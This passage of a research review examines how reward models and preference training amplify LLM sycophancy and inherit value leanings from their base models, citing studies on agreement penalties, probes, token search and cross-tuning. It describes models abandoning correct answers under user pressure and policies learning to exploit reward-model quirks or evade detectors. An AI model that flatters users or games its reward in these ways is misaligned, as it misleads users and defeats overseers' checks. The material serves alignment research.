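This result is exact if no answers tie for first place, because it doesn't depend on a training run that might stop short of its optimum. Only the ranking of answers matters, so a reward gap of 0.1 points has the same effect as a gap of 10. If every agreeing answer outranks every correcting one, the highest-scoring of four answers will agree 76% of the time for a model that originally agrees 30% of the time, and 8% of the time for one that originally agrees 2% of the time.

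Shapira and colleagues then measured how often real reward models favour agreement. They used question-and-answer prompts from *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023), designed to put pressure on a model. In some prompts the user suggests an answer, and in others they respond to the model's answer with "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" For each prompt, a language model wrote 64 answers under instructions to support the user and 64 under instructions to be accurate. Three open reward models, with about 0.4 billion to 7 billion parameters, scored all 128 answers.

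On roughly 30–40% of prompts, the agreeing answers had the higher average score. The share was slightly larger for the "Are you sure?" prompts and similar for all three reward models, so the larger ones were no better. All three still scored correction higher on most prompts, whereas a reward model whose scores didn't depend on agreement would presumably score each side higher about half the time. Even if average sycophancy falls, rewarding agreement on this minority of prompts is enough to cause harm on them.

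The percentage is rough. The model wrote the agreeing answers under instructions never to admit that the user might be wrong, so those answers were probably more confident in tone, and Shapira and colleagues acknowledge that some of the gap may reflect style. Some of the prompts also contain no mistake to correct. The user's guess is correct in more than a fifth of those listed, and one of the examples is a question about the model's favourite colour.

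Shapira and colleagues then tested whether these gaps predict the effect of optimization. They divided the prompts by the sign of the gap, drew $N$ new answers to each prompt from a separate supervised fine-tuned version of Llama 3 8B, and kept the answer that the reward model scored highest. As $N$ grew, sycophancy rose on the prompts where the gap favoured agreement and fell on the others. Some agreement between the gaps and these results was to be expected, because the same reward model was used to divide the prompts and choose the answers. But the test also showed that average scores on answers written to specification predicted the top-scoring answers of a different model, which the theory does not guarantee.

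They also found that the fine-tuned version of that model became more sycophantic after training with PPO. This fits the theory but doesn't test the prediction for individual prompts, because they report only the overall rate. In earlier work, Sharma and colleagues found that optimizing more strongly for the preference model behind Claude 2 increased some forms of sycophancy and reduced others. This is consistent with the theorem, since each form has its own covariance with the reward.

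### Subtracting a penalty for agreement

If the reward gap causes the increase, a developer could subtract it. Shapira and colleagues look for the policy that agrees with false beliefs no more often than the reference policy did, and otherwise stays as close as possible to the ordinary trained policy, measured by KL divergence. They prove that there is exactly one. Training reaches it by subtracting a fixed amount λ from the reward of every answer that agrees with a false belief:

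$$\lambda=\max\left\{0,\ \beta\log\frac{m_1}{m_0}\right\}$$

In the earlier example with β at 1, $m_1/m_0$ is 2.72 and λ is 1, which cancels the one-point gap. The model still agrees 30% of the time, as it did before training. Where the reward already favours correction enough to reduce agreement, λ is zero and training proceeds as usual. The penalty therefore stops amplification but leaves the inherited sycophancy in place. A developer who wanted less than 30% agreement would need a larger penalty.

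The formula gives a different λ for each prompt, which is impractical, so Shapira and colleagues also derive a single value that holds the average rate steady. They didn't try either version in training. Both need a detector that recognizes agreement in free text, including agreement by tone or selective emphasis, and that keeps working while the policy learns to get around it. The penalty also applies only when the user is wrong, so applying it requires knowing which beliefs are false. A developer with that knowledge could reward correct answers directly.

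Papadatos and Freedman (2024), in *Linear Probe Penalties Reduce LLM Sycophancy*, had already tried something similar. They used about 400 labelled examples to train a linear probe, a single layer that computes a sycophancy score from a reward model's internal activations. Training only on opinion questions would have made the probe classify all agreement as sycophancy, so they added film reviews with known correct labels and counted agreement as sycophantic only when the user was wrong. The probe classified 94% of held-out examples correctly.

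Papadatos and Freedman subtracted a multiple of the probe's score from the reward and tested the result with best-of-N on 300 poems. They measured sycophancy as how much warmer the feedback was when users said they liked a poem than when they said they disliked it. As $N$ rose to 32, the feedback became more sycophantic when chosen by the reward model UltraRM alone and less sycophantic when chosen by the corrected reward. Shapira and colleagues cite this as support for a single global penalty. The result shows that a learned detector can work under mild optimization, but Papadatos and Freedman set the penalty's size by a rule of thumb and didn't train a policy against it. With at most 32 samples to choose from, there was also little chance of finding answers that fool the probe, and Papadatos and Freedman note that other researchers have found probes brittle.

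Another approach needs no detector. Mytsyk, Zhang and Krishnamurthy (2026), in *Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning*, had a model answer each question several times and predict how its other answers would be distributed. Their reward favours accurate predictions and answers that are more common than predicted. It requires no correct answers or preference labels. After reinforcement learning on this reward, the model changed its answers under user pressure 4% of the time, down from 23%, and its accuracy under pressure rose from 80% to 93%. The benchmark consisted of true/false questions, and the method used considerably more compute than the alternatives trained on labels. The method also replaces the preference reward instead of correcting it, so these results don't show whether the penalty would work.

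### How far the assumptions hold

The covariance theorem assumes that training can change the answers to one prompt without affecting the answers to any other. A real network shares its weights across all prompts, and training stops before the optimum. Papadatos and Freedman's results may show the effect of these differences. Best-of-N with another reward model, Starling-RM, made the chat model OpenChat-3.5 less sycophantic. But Starling-LM, which other researchers had made by training OpenChat-3.5 against the same reward model, was slightly more sycophantic than OpenChat-3.5. That increase was measured on only 100 poems, but best-of-N evidently does not always predict the effect of a full training run.

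The starting rate $p$ is often high by the time preference training begins. In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) scored three open model families on three sycophancy tests after each stage of training. After supervised fine-tuning, the models scored between 51% and 92%. Preference training raised the score in only four of nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 points, and lowered it in four others. The large increases in the worked examples are possible in theory but were not typical of these models.

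One explanation is that the reward favours correction on most prompts, as Shapira and colleagues found. Another is that an average score is a poor guide to $p(1-p)$, which applies to one prompt at a time. If a model agrees half the time on every prompt, optimization can change its rate of agreement substantially. A model that always agrees on half the prompts and never on the rest has the same average, but optimization can't change its rate of agreement because $p(1-p)$ is zero on every prompt.

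A model's confidence in a fact also predicts $p$ poorly once a user objects. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar et al., 2026) measured how confident models were in correct answers before any user disagreed. Base models mostly kept their answers when a user only asked if they were sure. Every later checkpoint abandoned its answers more often than its base model, including those with only supervised fine-tuning. When the user named a wrong alternative, OLMo 2 models at every stage of post-training abandoned even their most confident answers. Yao and colleagues also note that Shapira and colleagues began their measurements with an instruction-tuned model. Part of what preference training amplifies may therefore come from supervised fine-tuning, with the base model contributing little.

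**Unlimited data.** In the theory, the reward model learns from every possible pair of answers to every prompt, so a reward gap on a prompt must come from people's choices on that prompt. Real preference data cover relatively few prompts, so a gap can also arise from how the model generalizes. Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, studied the DPO stage of OLMo 3 7B. The model abandoned correct answers under user pressure 12% of the time before this stage and 32% of the time after it. (On a different test of pressure, Yang and colleagues found a rise of only 3.3 points for the same model family and stage, so the size of the effect depends heavily on the test.)

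A preference for agreement in the data can't easily explain the rise. An AI judge found agreement in 5.9% of chosen answers and 6.4% of rejected ones. When exactly one answer in a pair endorsed a user's false premise, it was the chosen answer 10.6% of the time. Based on this mixed-pair statistic, the data should have made the model more willing to correct people.

The better predictor was which models had written the answers. In about half the data, Qwen3-32B wrote every chosen answer and the much smaller Qwen3-0.6B wrote every rejected one. The larger model was 22.5 times as likely as the smaller one to give way under pressure. Training on this part of the data alone produced a sycophancy rate of 35%, and swapping the chosen and rejected labels lowered it to 0.6%. Across 15 pairs of answer-writing models, the log of the ratio between the two writers' sycophancy rates accounted for 76% of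 the variation in the trained model's rate.

These results undermine the inference from a bias in the reward to a bias in the annotators. They are consistent with the covariance theorem, which takes the reward as given and applies equally to the implicit reward in DPO. Blank and colleagues found that the effect was spread across the whole dataset, and removing the 60,000 examples that seemed most responsible did not reduce it. A developer who searched this data for signs that annotators favoured agreement would have found nothing to correct.

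## Experiments: reward models trained on the same preferences from different models

The OLMo results traced a leaning in the reward to the models that wrote the answers. Another possible source is the weights that the reward model starts from. The direct test is to train several reward models on identical preferences, each from a different starting model, and compare their scores. Christian and colleagues did this in their 2026 study, after finding systematic differences among reward models that other developers had released. (What they call a reward model's base model is usually an instruction-tuned model, which has already been through its own developer's fine-tuning and preference training.)

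### Scoring every one-word answer

Reward models score answers but don't write them, so someone has to choose which answers to compare them on, and that choice can affect the result. In *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025) avoided this problem by scoring every possible single-token answer to a prompt, a method they call exhaustive token search. A language model's vocabulary is a fixed list of tokens, about 256,000 for Google's Gemma models and 128,000 for Meta's Llama 3. They used the prompt "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?", scored each token as the answer, and sorted the tokens by score.

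The best-known result comes from two small reward models that one developer had trained on the same preference data. The one built from Gemma 2 2B scored "LOVE" highest, followed by "felicity" and several other spellings of "love". The one built from Llama 3.2 3B scored three spellings of "freedom" highest, but "LOVE" came fourth, only 0.11 points behind. Under the Bradley–Terry model, that gap corresponds to a 53% chance that a person would choose "freedom" over "LOVE".

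Christian and colleagues studied ten reward models with 2 to 27 billion parameters, taken from the leaderboard of RewardBench, a benchmark that tests how often a reward model prefers the better answer. They measured how similarly each pair of models ranked the tokens. Whether two models shared a base model explained about a quarter of the variance in similarity (R² = .27, reported in the 2026 study).

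When Christian and colleagues put base model, developer, size and leaderboard position into one regression, leaderboard position accounted for nearly all the explained variance, and the effect of the base model (p < .10) fell short of the usual significance threshold. But leaderboard position and base model were correlated. The three highest-ranked models were all built from Gemma 2 27B, the next six from Llama models of 3 to 8 billion parameters, and the last from Gemma 2 2B. With only these ten models, it isn't possible to separate the effect of being built from Gemma from the effect of being large and accurate.

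### Agency and communion

Christian and colleagues used word lists from psychology to draw conclusions about values from a list of tokens. The main one covers the "Big Two" dimensions. Agency concerns a person's own goals ("success", "skills", "freedom"), and communion concerns relationships with others ("love", "friends", "family"). They expanded the word stems in the original dictionary by hand into 963 words, including 162 nouns.

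They also widened the set of prompts from three to 54. Half ask for the best thing and half for the worst. The positive prompts, for example, combine three adjectives ("best", "greatest", "most good") with three endings ("ever", "in the world", "of all time") and three ways of asking for a single word. For each prompt and each of the ten reward models, they took the median rank of the agency nouns and of the communion nouns.

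On positive prompts, the Llama-based reward models ranked agency words higher than the Gemma-based models did, and the Gemma-based models ranked communion words higher. The differences were moderate, with a Cohen's d of 0.40 to 0.43. This means that the group averages were about 0.4 standard deviations apart, and the groups overlapped heavily. If both groups' ranks followed bell curves with the same spread, a result drawn at random from the higher group would rank above one from the lower group about 61% of the time.

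The pattern reversed on the negative prompts. When prompted for the worst thing, Llama-based models ranked communion words higher than Gemma-based models did, and Gemma-based models ranked agency words higher than Llama-based models did. This suggests that the reward models were not scoring a word like "success" highly just because it is common and well-formed, since they would then have done so whatever the question.

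Differences between the groups on a second word list, for moral foundations, reversed less consistently on negative prompts. On positive prompts, Llama-based models favoured words about authority and fairness, while Gemma-based models favoured words about care, loyalty and sanctity. Only the difference for care reversed on negative prompts. For authority, loyalty and sanctity, the same group ranked the words higher whether the prompt asked for the best thing or the worst, which looks more like a tendency to score certain words highly than like a value.

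The claim that Llama favours agency is also only relative to Gemma. Among their ten highest-scoring tokens, the Gemma-based models had an average of five communion words and no agency words. The Llama-based models averaged 3.7 communion words and 2.3 agency words, so they also had more communion words than agency words.

Size remains a problem in this comparison, since three of the four Gemma-based models are much larger than any of the Llama-based ones. Some of the ten also share a developer or training data. The released models could therefore suggest an effect of the starting model but couldn't establish one. (The 2025 search also found very low scores for words naming some minority groups, which Christian and colleagues attribute to the preference data.)

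### Tracing the difference back

If the reward models inherited the difference, it should already be present in the models they were built from. Christian and colleagues measured the probability that the instruction-tuned versions of Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B assigned to 82 of the nouns as the next token after the prompt. As with the reward models, Llama ranked agency words higher on positive prompts, Gemma ranked communion words higher, and both differences reversed on negative prompts. The pretrained versions, before any instruction tuning, showed the same pattern.

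They then looked for the largest differences between the two models without using a word list. The optimal policy under a KL penalty is the reference policy rescaled by reward, and that formula can be run backwards. Given a model before and after training, the reward that would explain the change is

$$r(y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi_{\text{after}}(y)}{\pi_{\text{before}}(y)}+\text{constant}$$

The algebra doesn't require the two models to be related. Gemma can be treated as the "before" model and Llama as the "after" model, even though neither was trained from the other. The result is an implicit reward model that measures how the two differ.

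The plain log-ratio has a practical flaw. Most tokens are junk that neither model would ever write, and tiny probabilities can still have enormous ratios. Christian and colleagues therefore multiply the log-ratio by the average of the two probabilities, which gives the mixture-weighted log-ratio:

$$\text{MWLR}(y)=\frac{p(y)+q(y)}{2}\,\big(\log q(y)-\log p(y)\big)$$

Here $p$ is Gemma's probability and $q$ is Llama's, so a positive value means that Llama favours the token. With invented probabilities, the calculation looks like this:

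| Token | Gemma | Llama | Log-ratio | Average probability | MWLR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Freedom" | 2% | 30% | 2.71 | 16% | 0.43 |
| "Love" | 60% | 20% | −1.10 | 40% | −0.44 |
| A scrap of code | one in a trillion | one in 100 million | 9.21 | almost 0 | almost 0 |

The plain log-ratio would rank the scrap of code far above "Freedom". The weighted version gives the code almost no weight, because neither model would produce it as an answer.

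To check that the MWLR finds real differences, they fine-tuned a copy of Gemma to answer such prompts with one of ten words about authority, such as "obedience" and "hierarchy", then compared it with the original. The MWLR placed all ten words in its top ten when the test used the same chat format as the fine-tuning. Several other weightings did too, but the MWLR held up better than most when the format changed. Swapping the two models also only reverses the MWLR's ranking, which is convenient.

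For the real pair, the token that most favoured Llama, out of about 85,500 shared tokens, was "Freedom", with a score of 0.50. At the other end were the two asterisks that open bold text, followed by "Love", at −0.39. The largest differences between the two models therefore include a formatting token and the two words that had stood out in the reward models.

Christian and colleagues repeated the comparison for every pairing of seven Llama 3 models (1 to 70 billion parameters) with three Gemma 2 models (2 to 27 billion), all instruction-tuned. "Freedom" scored above "Love" in all 21 pairs. The pairs involve only ten models from two companies, so they are not independent tests, but the consistent result makes it unlikely that the difference is peculiar to one model or size.

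The gap between the two words also tended to grow with model size. With Llama 3.2 3B held fixed, it was 0.89 against the smallest Gemma, 1.45 against the middle one and 1.94 against the largest. This growth may partly reflect confidence rather than values. A model that puts almost all its probability on one answer has very little left for the others, which increases the log-ratio for any answer that the other model still gives often.

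### Training from different starts on the same data

In the controlled experiment, Christian and colleagues trained their own reward models from the instruction-tuned Llama 3.2 3B and Gemma 2 2B. They trained both on the same comparisons with the same settings, making two passes through the data. One source was Skywork, a set of about 77,000 comparisons. The other was Unified Feedback, from which they drew subsets of 13,000, 27,000, 53,000 and 106,000. They saved each model every 1,000 steps and ran the token search on the saved copies.

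On the Skywork data, the gap between the two reward models was widest at the start of training. It narrowed over the first four checkpoints, then levelled off about a third of the way through, when each model had seen roughly 50,000 comparisons. The gap did not close, and the remaining new comparisons and a second pass through the data changed it little.

The gap narrowed because training on the same data moved the two models towards each other. Among the words that moved most, agency words such as "choice" rose in the Gemma-based model's ranking, while communion words such as "neighbors" and "volunteers" fell. In the Llama-based model's ranking, "families" and "marriages" rose, while "accuracy" and "decision" fell. One would expect this if the data mildly favored a balance of agency and communion between the two models' starting points.

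Across the finished models, the amount of data mattered more than its source, which had little effect. Christian and colleagues estimate that mitigating the difference between Llama and Gemma took about 100,000 comparisons or more. Some public datasets, including Skywork, are smaller than that, and others are larger.

The estimate is rough because it rests on a handful of runs in which the number of training steps grew with the number of comparisons. Every run made two passes through its data, so the run with 106,000 comparisons took about eight times as many steps as the run with 13,000. The levelling off on Skywork suggests that extra steps alone don't close the gap, but a cleaner test would vary the number of comparisons but not the number of steps.

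The figure also doesn't apply to other starting models. In an exploratory extension, Christian and colleagues added Alibaba's Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct. The Qwen-based reward model favoured communion more strongly than the Gemma-based one. Its distance from the others didn't narrow during training on the Skywork data and may have widened, and a gap remained after 106,000 comparisons.

A gap also survived in a pair of reward models that other researchers had built from Llama and Gemma with more than 630,000 comparisons. The training method probably contributed to this gap, so the result doesn't prove that no realistic amount of data is enough to remove it. These models, called GRMs, keep the starting model's ability to write text, and their training adds a term to protect that ability. This could easily preserve the starting model's leanings too. Christian and colleagues acknowledge this and call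 for targeted experiments. The "Love" and "Freedom" pair are also GRMs, so the most quoted example comes from a method that may exaggerate the effect.

Their own training runs have a similar weakness. They used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes the original weights and trains a much smaller set of added ones. The same data might move a reward model further from its starting point if all the weights were trained, and models larger than 3 billion parameters might behave differently. The experiment is strong evidence that reward models trained on identical preferences can keep different leanings, but weaker evidence about how much data a developer would need to remove them.

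### From single words to whole answers

People rarely ask an assistant to name the greatest thing ever in one word, and preference datasets contain few such answers. The reward models' highest-scoring tokens show how different this task is from their training. After training on Skywork, the Llama-based model's top five tokens included "groot" and ".SUCCESS", and the Qwen-based model's top token was "ERCHANTABILITY", part of a word found in software licences. Taking the median over many words reduces the effect of these odd tokens, but it can't show whether the same bias would determine which of two good paragraphs a reward model scores higher.

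The 2026 study cites the earlier one for evidence on longer answers. In the earlier study, Christian and colleagues used a search method from jailbreak research that swaps one token at a time to raise the score. The highest-scoring strings of two or three tokens were built around "LIFE" and "LOVE", and one of the best longer strings contained the phrase "authentic Love". But the only model they name for these searches is the small Gemma-based one. The results suggest that its bias toward love extends beyond single words, but they don't show whether a Llama-based model would differ.

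*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) provides better evidence on whole answers, though for a different bias. The researchers had eight language models answer 977 prompts and had many reward models rank the answers. The reward models had started from Llama, Qwen or Tulu 3 (a family of open models that the Allen Institute for AI built from Llama's pretrained weights). When grouped by starting model, each group ranked answers from its own starting model or that model's close relatives somewhat higher than the other groups did. Differences in quality can't explain this, since every group ranked the same answers. Training on Tulu's preference data also raised the scores of Tulu's answers, but the effect of the starting model remained among reward models trained on the same data.

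The 2025 token search by Christian and colleagues also suggests that a starting model's probabilities could carry over into a reward model's scores. Most of the ten reward models they tested gave higher scores to words that are more common in English, even when the prompt asked for the worst thing ever. After controlling for how positive or negative the words were, they still found the effect in two to eight of the ten models, depending on the prompt. They suspect the effect leaked in from pretraining, though preference data that rewarded plain wording could produce the same result.

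None of these experiments trained a policy on the competing reward models to test whether its answers became more agentic or more communal. Christian and colleagues infer an effect on finished assistants from the reward models' highest-scoring tokens. The inference is reasonable, but most prompts give an assistant little opportunity to express either value.

### Pretraining or post-training?

The title of the 2026 study attributes the biases to pretraining. The evidence is that the pretrained versions of Gemma and Llama already differ in the same direction. But the reward models started from instruction-tuned versions. Google and Meta had used different fine-tuning and preference training to make those versions, and this training could have added to the difference or replaced part of it.

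Tables in the 2025 paper suggest that instruction tuning changed these preferences. "Love" was the most likely first token for the instruction-tuned Gemma 2 2B, but it wasn't among the 20 most likely for the pretrained version, whose top 20 were mostly openers such as "The" and "Well". In the largest Gemma 2, "Love" already ranked first after pretraining. "Pizza", "God" and "Chocolate" also ranked high at that stage, but they dropped out of the top ranks after instruction tuning. The pretrained models saw the question in a plainer format, which may account for some of the difference. Instruction tuning seems to have kept some of the pretrained model's most likely answers and removed others.

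Malik and colleagues held both the pretraining and the preference data fixed. They trained reward models on one mixture of preference data, starting from Llama 3.1 8B and from several models post-trained from it. In most categories of their benchmark, a reward model has to pick the one good answer out of four. The reward model that started from the pretrained weights scored 64.9. Those that started from three stages of Tulu 3 scored 68.2 to 68.7, and the one that started from Meta's own instruction-tuned version scored 72.8. The starting model's post-training therefore changed the score by up to 7.9 points.

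Reward models that started from Tulu's later stages did worse on safety and better on most other subjects than the one that started from its SFT stage. Malik and colleagues report that the Tulu models themselves changed in the same way. These scores measure skill rather than values, and each is the best from a search over training settings. But if skills learned in post-training carry over to the reward model, leanings probably do too.

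To settle whether the agency gap originates in pretraining, researchers could train reward models directly from the pretrained weights of Llama and Gemma, repeat this from the instruction-tuned weights, and compare the two gaps. Malik and colleagues trained reward models from the pretrained weights of Llama and Qwen but didn't measure values. The training runs by Christian and colleagues show that the gap comes from the starting model, but until someone combines the two designs, the case that it originates in pretraining rests on the matching probabilities.

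### Changing only the random seed

Gemma and Llama differ in their data, design and makers, so a gap between them doesn't show which part of pretraining matters. In *Helping or Herding?*, an earlier study, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) removed nearly all of these differences. They pretrained the language model T5 five times at each of three sizes, from 220 million to 3 billion parameters. The five versions at each size differed only in the random seed, which set the initial weights and which part of a shared text collection each version saw. They then trained five reward models from each version on the same preferences, again varying only the seed.

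The 25 reward models of a given size were almost equally accurate on held-out comparisons like those in the training data, but they often chose different answers when selecting the best of many new ones. With 16 summaries to choose from, two of the largest reward models chose the same one 57% of the time if they shared a pretrained model and 40% if they didn't. With 64 summaries, the figures were 43% and 26%. The pretraining seed therefore had an effect that training on preferences didn't remove and ordinary accuracy tests couldn't detect.

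This supports the idea that preference data leave many scores undetermined, so those scores depend on the starting weights. It also complicates the comparison between Llama and Gemma, because two reward models can disagree through chance in pretraining even if they learned from the same kind of text. Christian and colleagues argue that random seeds would be unlikely to push 21 pairs of models, of many sizes, in the same direction. The consistent direction suggests a cause that the models in each family have in common, but that could be the pretraining text, the design or the company's post-training recipe.

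When Eisenstein and colleagues trained policies with PPO, the reward models' rankings of a policy's answers diverged further as the policy adapted to one of them, especially when β was small and the reward models came from different pretraining runs. The policy was evidently learning the quirks of the reward model that scored it.

Averaging the scores of reward models from different pretraining runs is a partial remedy. With best-of-64 on summaries, the chosen summary beat the SFT model's 90% of the time when the scores were averaged over reward models from five pretraining runs, 87% when they were averaged over five reward models from a single run, and 85% with one reward model. A larger reward model trained on the same preferences determined which summary was better.

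Averaging reward models cancels only the errors that differ between them. When the researchers trained an assistant for helpfulness, about half its answers became lists, although lists made up only about 8% of both the preferred and the rejected answers in the data. Most of the individual reward models pushed the policy toward lists, so averaging them didn't help. By the same logic, a developer could average Llama-based and Gemma-based reward models to reduce the gap in agency, but this wouldn't reduce a leaning that both inherited from similar web text.

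### Should the reward model and the policy share a lineage?

If reward models inherit leanings from their starting models, a developer might want one that started from a different model than the policy did. Malik and colleagues found a practical drawback to doing so. They trained the SFT version of Tulu 3 8B with PPO against 17 different reward models. The table shows the runs whose reward models shared training settings but differed in starting model or preference data. The last column gives the trained policy's average score on nine tests of skill, which was 54.1 before PPO.

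| Reward model started from | Preference data | Score on RewardBench 2 | Best of 16 | After PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu 3 8B SFT | Tulu and Skywork | 67.9 | 53.8 | 60.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct (two runs) | Tulu and Skywork | 72.9 and 71.9 | 56.4 and 55.7 | 54.5 and 55.8 |
| Tulu 3 8B SFT (two runs) | Tulu | 60.0 and 59.1 | 53.6 and 53.0 | 59.5 and 60.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | Tulu | 69.4 | 54.7 | 56.4 |

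The Llama-based reward models scored higher on the benchmark and were better at choosing among 16 finished answers, but they barely improved the policy in training. Malik and colleagues conclude that the reward model should come from the same lineage as the policy. "Lineage" can only mean post-training here, because Tulu 3 and Llama 3.1 Instruct both descend from the same pretrained model. Only three of the 17 reward models came from outside the lineage, so the size of the penalty for a mismatch is uncertain, though it persisted when the researchers lowered β from 0.05 to 0.0325. The preference data mattered as well. With two Tulu-based reward models trained only on Skywork's comparisons, whose prompts differed from those used in PPO, the policy scored 57.0 and 58.5.

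This advice seems to conflict with the results on random seeds, where reward models with different origins were useful because they made different mistakes, but both findings can be true. Eisenstein and colleagues averaged several reward models, while Malik and colleagues used one at a time. A single reward model whose origin differs from that of the model it scores may judge answers poorly when they are written in a style it wasn't trained on.

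When the reward model and the reference policy come from the same model, as advised, that model's biases can enter through both the reward and the penalty, as in the calculation with the typicality term. The skill tests wouldn't reveal this. A reward model from another family might offset those biases or add its own. Malik and colleagues didn't measure values or social bias in the trained policies, so their runs don't show whether a bias gets stronger when the reward model and the policy come from the same model.

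## Experiments: swapping and tracking the stages of training

Those experiments did not show whether the reward models' biases came from pretraining or from later stages. Researchers have tried to separate the effects of these stages in two ways. Some fine-tune two pretrained models on each of two datasets, then check whether the resulting models group by pretraining or by fine-tuning data. Others measure one model after each stage of training. Researchers attributed the biases to pretraining in the main experiment of the first kind, and to SFT in the main experiment of the second kind.

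### Biases that appear after fine-tuning

In *Instructed to Bias* (2023), Itzhak, Stanovsky and colleagues compared pretrained models with their tuned versions on three well-known errors of human judgement. One was the certainty effect, a tendency to prefer a sure payoff to a gamble that is worth more on average. In the control question, the model chooses between a 20% chance of $4,000 and a 25% chance of $3,000. The treatment question multiplies both chances by four, giving an 80% chance of $4,000 or a certain $3,000. The $4,000 gamble has the higher average payoff in both questions, but people tend to switch to the $3,000 when it is certain.

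The bias score is the share of treatment questions on which the model picks the tempting option, minus the share of control questions on which it does. A model that picks it on 90% of treatment questions and 70% of control questions scores 0.20. A negative score means the model leans the opposite way from people.

A second error was belief bias, which is judging an argument by whether its conclusion is believable instead of whether it follows. The researchers scored valid and invalid arguments separately. The table gives scores before and after tuning:

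| Bias | GPT-3 to text-davinci-003 | T5 to Flan-T5 | Mistral 7B to its Instruct version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certainty effect | 0.00 to 0.67 | 0.09 to 0.17 | 0.03 to 0.29 |
| Belief bias, valid arguments | 0.00 to 0.21 | −0.03 to 0.50 | 0.01 to 0.26 |
| Belief bias, invalid arguments | 0.04 to 0.65 | 0.03 to 0.39 | 0.05 to 0.31 |

The third error, the decoy effect, showed no consistent pattern. In the GPT-3 family, Itzhak and colleagues also tested text-davinci-002, which they treat as instruction-tuned without RLHF. It scored 0.24 on the certainty effect and 0.19 and 0.55 on belief bias. Assuming the two models don't differ in other important ways, most of the belief bias was present before RLHF, while most of the certainty effect appeared with RLHF.

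These scores don't establish that fine-tuning creates the biases. A model that answers at random also scores zero, so a pretrained model could have a leaning that shows only after fine-tuning has taught it to answer such questions. The researchers also measured the two kinds of model differently, comparing the probabilities of a fixed list of answers for pretrained models but having tuned models write their answers out.

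### Cross-tuning

Two years later, Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025), in *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, tested that possibility with a method they call cross-tuning. They fine-tuned two pretrained models, the Allen Institute's OLMo-7B and Google's older T5-11B, separately on each model's instruction data. OLMo's data was Tulu-2, a set of conversations with an assistant. T5's was Flan, which combines more than 1,000 language tasks. They trained each of the four combinations with three random seeds and measured 32 cognitive biases, including anchoring, loss aversion and stereotyping, in the resulting 12 models.

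Belief bias on valid arguments gave one of the clearest results. Before fine-tuning, OLMo and T5 both scored close to zero. Afterwards, OLMo averaged −0.20 with Tulu-2 and −0.23 with Flan, while T5 averaged 0.08 with Tulu-2 and 0.10 with Flan. The choice of instruction data made almost no difference, but the two models moved in opposite directions, which could not have been seen from their scores before fine-tuning.

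To compare models on everything at once, Itzhak and colleagues put each model's 32 scores into a list, its bias vector, and calculated how far apart the vectors were. They then grouped the models by pretrained model, grouped them again by instruction data, and asked which grouping fitted better. Their main measure was the silhouette score. For one model, let $a$ be its average distance to the others in its group and $b$ its average distance to those in the other group. Its silhouette is

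$$s=\frac{b-a}{\max(a,b)}$$

The score for a grouping is the average over all models. It approaches 1 when the groups are tight and far apart and is near 0 when they overlap.

Grouping by pretrained model scored 0.104 and grouping by instruction data scored 0.028, against 0.014 for random groups. Only the grouping by pretrained model passed a test in which the researchers shuffled the labels 100 times. When they used separate scores for each of 200 scenarios per bias, both groupings passed, at 0.066 for pretrained model and 0.034 for instruction data, so the instruction data did have a detectable effect.

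All of these scores are low, and a clustering algorithm that chose its own two groups also reached only 0.104. In the underlying distances, two models with the same pretraining were about 11% closer to each other than two with different pretraining, and sharing instruction data brought models about 4% closer. Pretraining was therefore the stronger of two weak influences on the overall pattern. Chance accounted for some of the remaining variation. For example, OLMo's three runs on Tulu-2 scored −0.53, −0.44 and 0.27 on status-quo bias, although their scores on a general knowledge test were within a point of each other.

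"Pretraining" in this comparison also includes differences between OLMo and T5 in size, architecture and fine-tuning settings, as well as in the text they learned from. T5 has a separate network for reading the question, which OLMo lacks. The fine-tuning settings depended on the model, so T5, for example, learned from answers of at most 128 tokens whichever dataset it was given.

To save computing power, Itzhak and colleagues also made the fine-tuning lighter than the original, using LoRA and cutting Flan from 15 million examples to 350,000. Google's Flan-T5 scored 0.50 on belief bias for valid arguments, 0.86 on status-quo bias and 0.90 on in-group bias. The more lightly tuned models averaged 0.10, 0.19 and 0.19. Heavier training on the same collection evidently can produce much larger biases, so the experiment probably understates how much instruction data can bias a model.

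A second comparison partly answers both objections. It used six models that other developers had made by fully fine-tuning Llama 2 7B or Mistral 7B on Tulu-2 or ShareGPT. The two pretrained models have similar architectures, and ShareGPT is a set of users' conversations with ChatGPT. Grouping by pretrained model scored 0.096, and grouping by instruction data scored 0.014. But there are only ten ways to divide six models into two groups of three, so even if grouping by pretrained model scored highest, that would happen by chance one time in ten. Itzhak and colleagues don't report this result as statistically significant.

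The two comparisons show that SFT on ordinary instruction data can leave differences between pretrained models in place. Neither included a preference stage, so they don't show how preference training would affect those differences.

### Following stances through training

Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Value Drifts*, used the second design. They started from four pretrained models, two from the Llama 3 family and two from Qwen 3, with 3 to 8 billion parameters. They fine-tuned each model, then trained it on preference data, and saved copies along the way.

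Their test has 550 questions on 11 contested topics, such as "Should we close the gates and stop immigration?" Each saved model answered every question five times. GPT-4o then estimated how likely each answer was to support the topic, oppose it or stay neutral, and the researchers averaged these estimates. On a sample of 100 answers, their own reading agreed with GPT-4o's 92% of the time. They define a stance's drift as the change in its average estimate between two points in training.

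SFT changed the models' stances quickly, and the direction depended on the dataset. Training the 3-billion-parameter Llama on WildChat, a collection of real conversations with GPT-3.5, raised its neutral share on immigration by 38 percentage points. The share came close to its peak within the first 9% of training. Training on Alpaca, a set of synthetic instructions and answers, raised the neutral share by only 1 point and support by 15.

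The training data had the same leanings. On the test topics, 72% of WildChat's examples were neutral, while 67% of Alpaca's were supportive. The researchers examined 500 of the neutral WildChat examples and found that 62% were refusals and the rest were balanced discussions. Much of a WildChat-trained model's neutrality therefore comes from GPT-3.5's refusals, which are a result of OpenAI's training and not of Llama's pretraining text.

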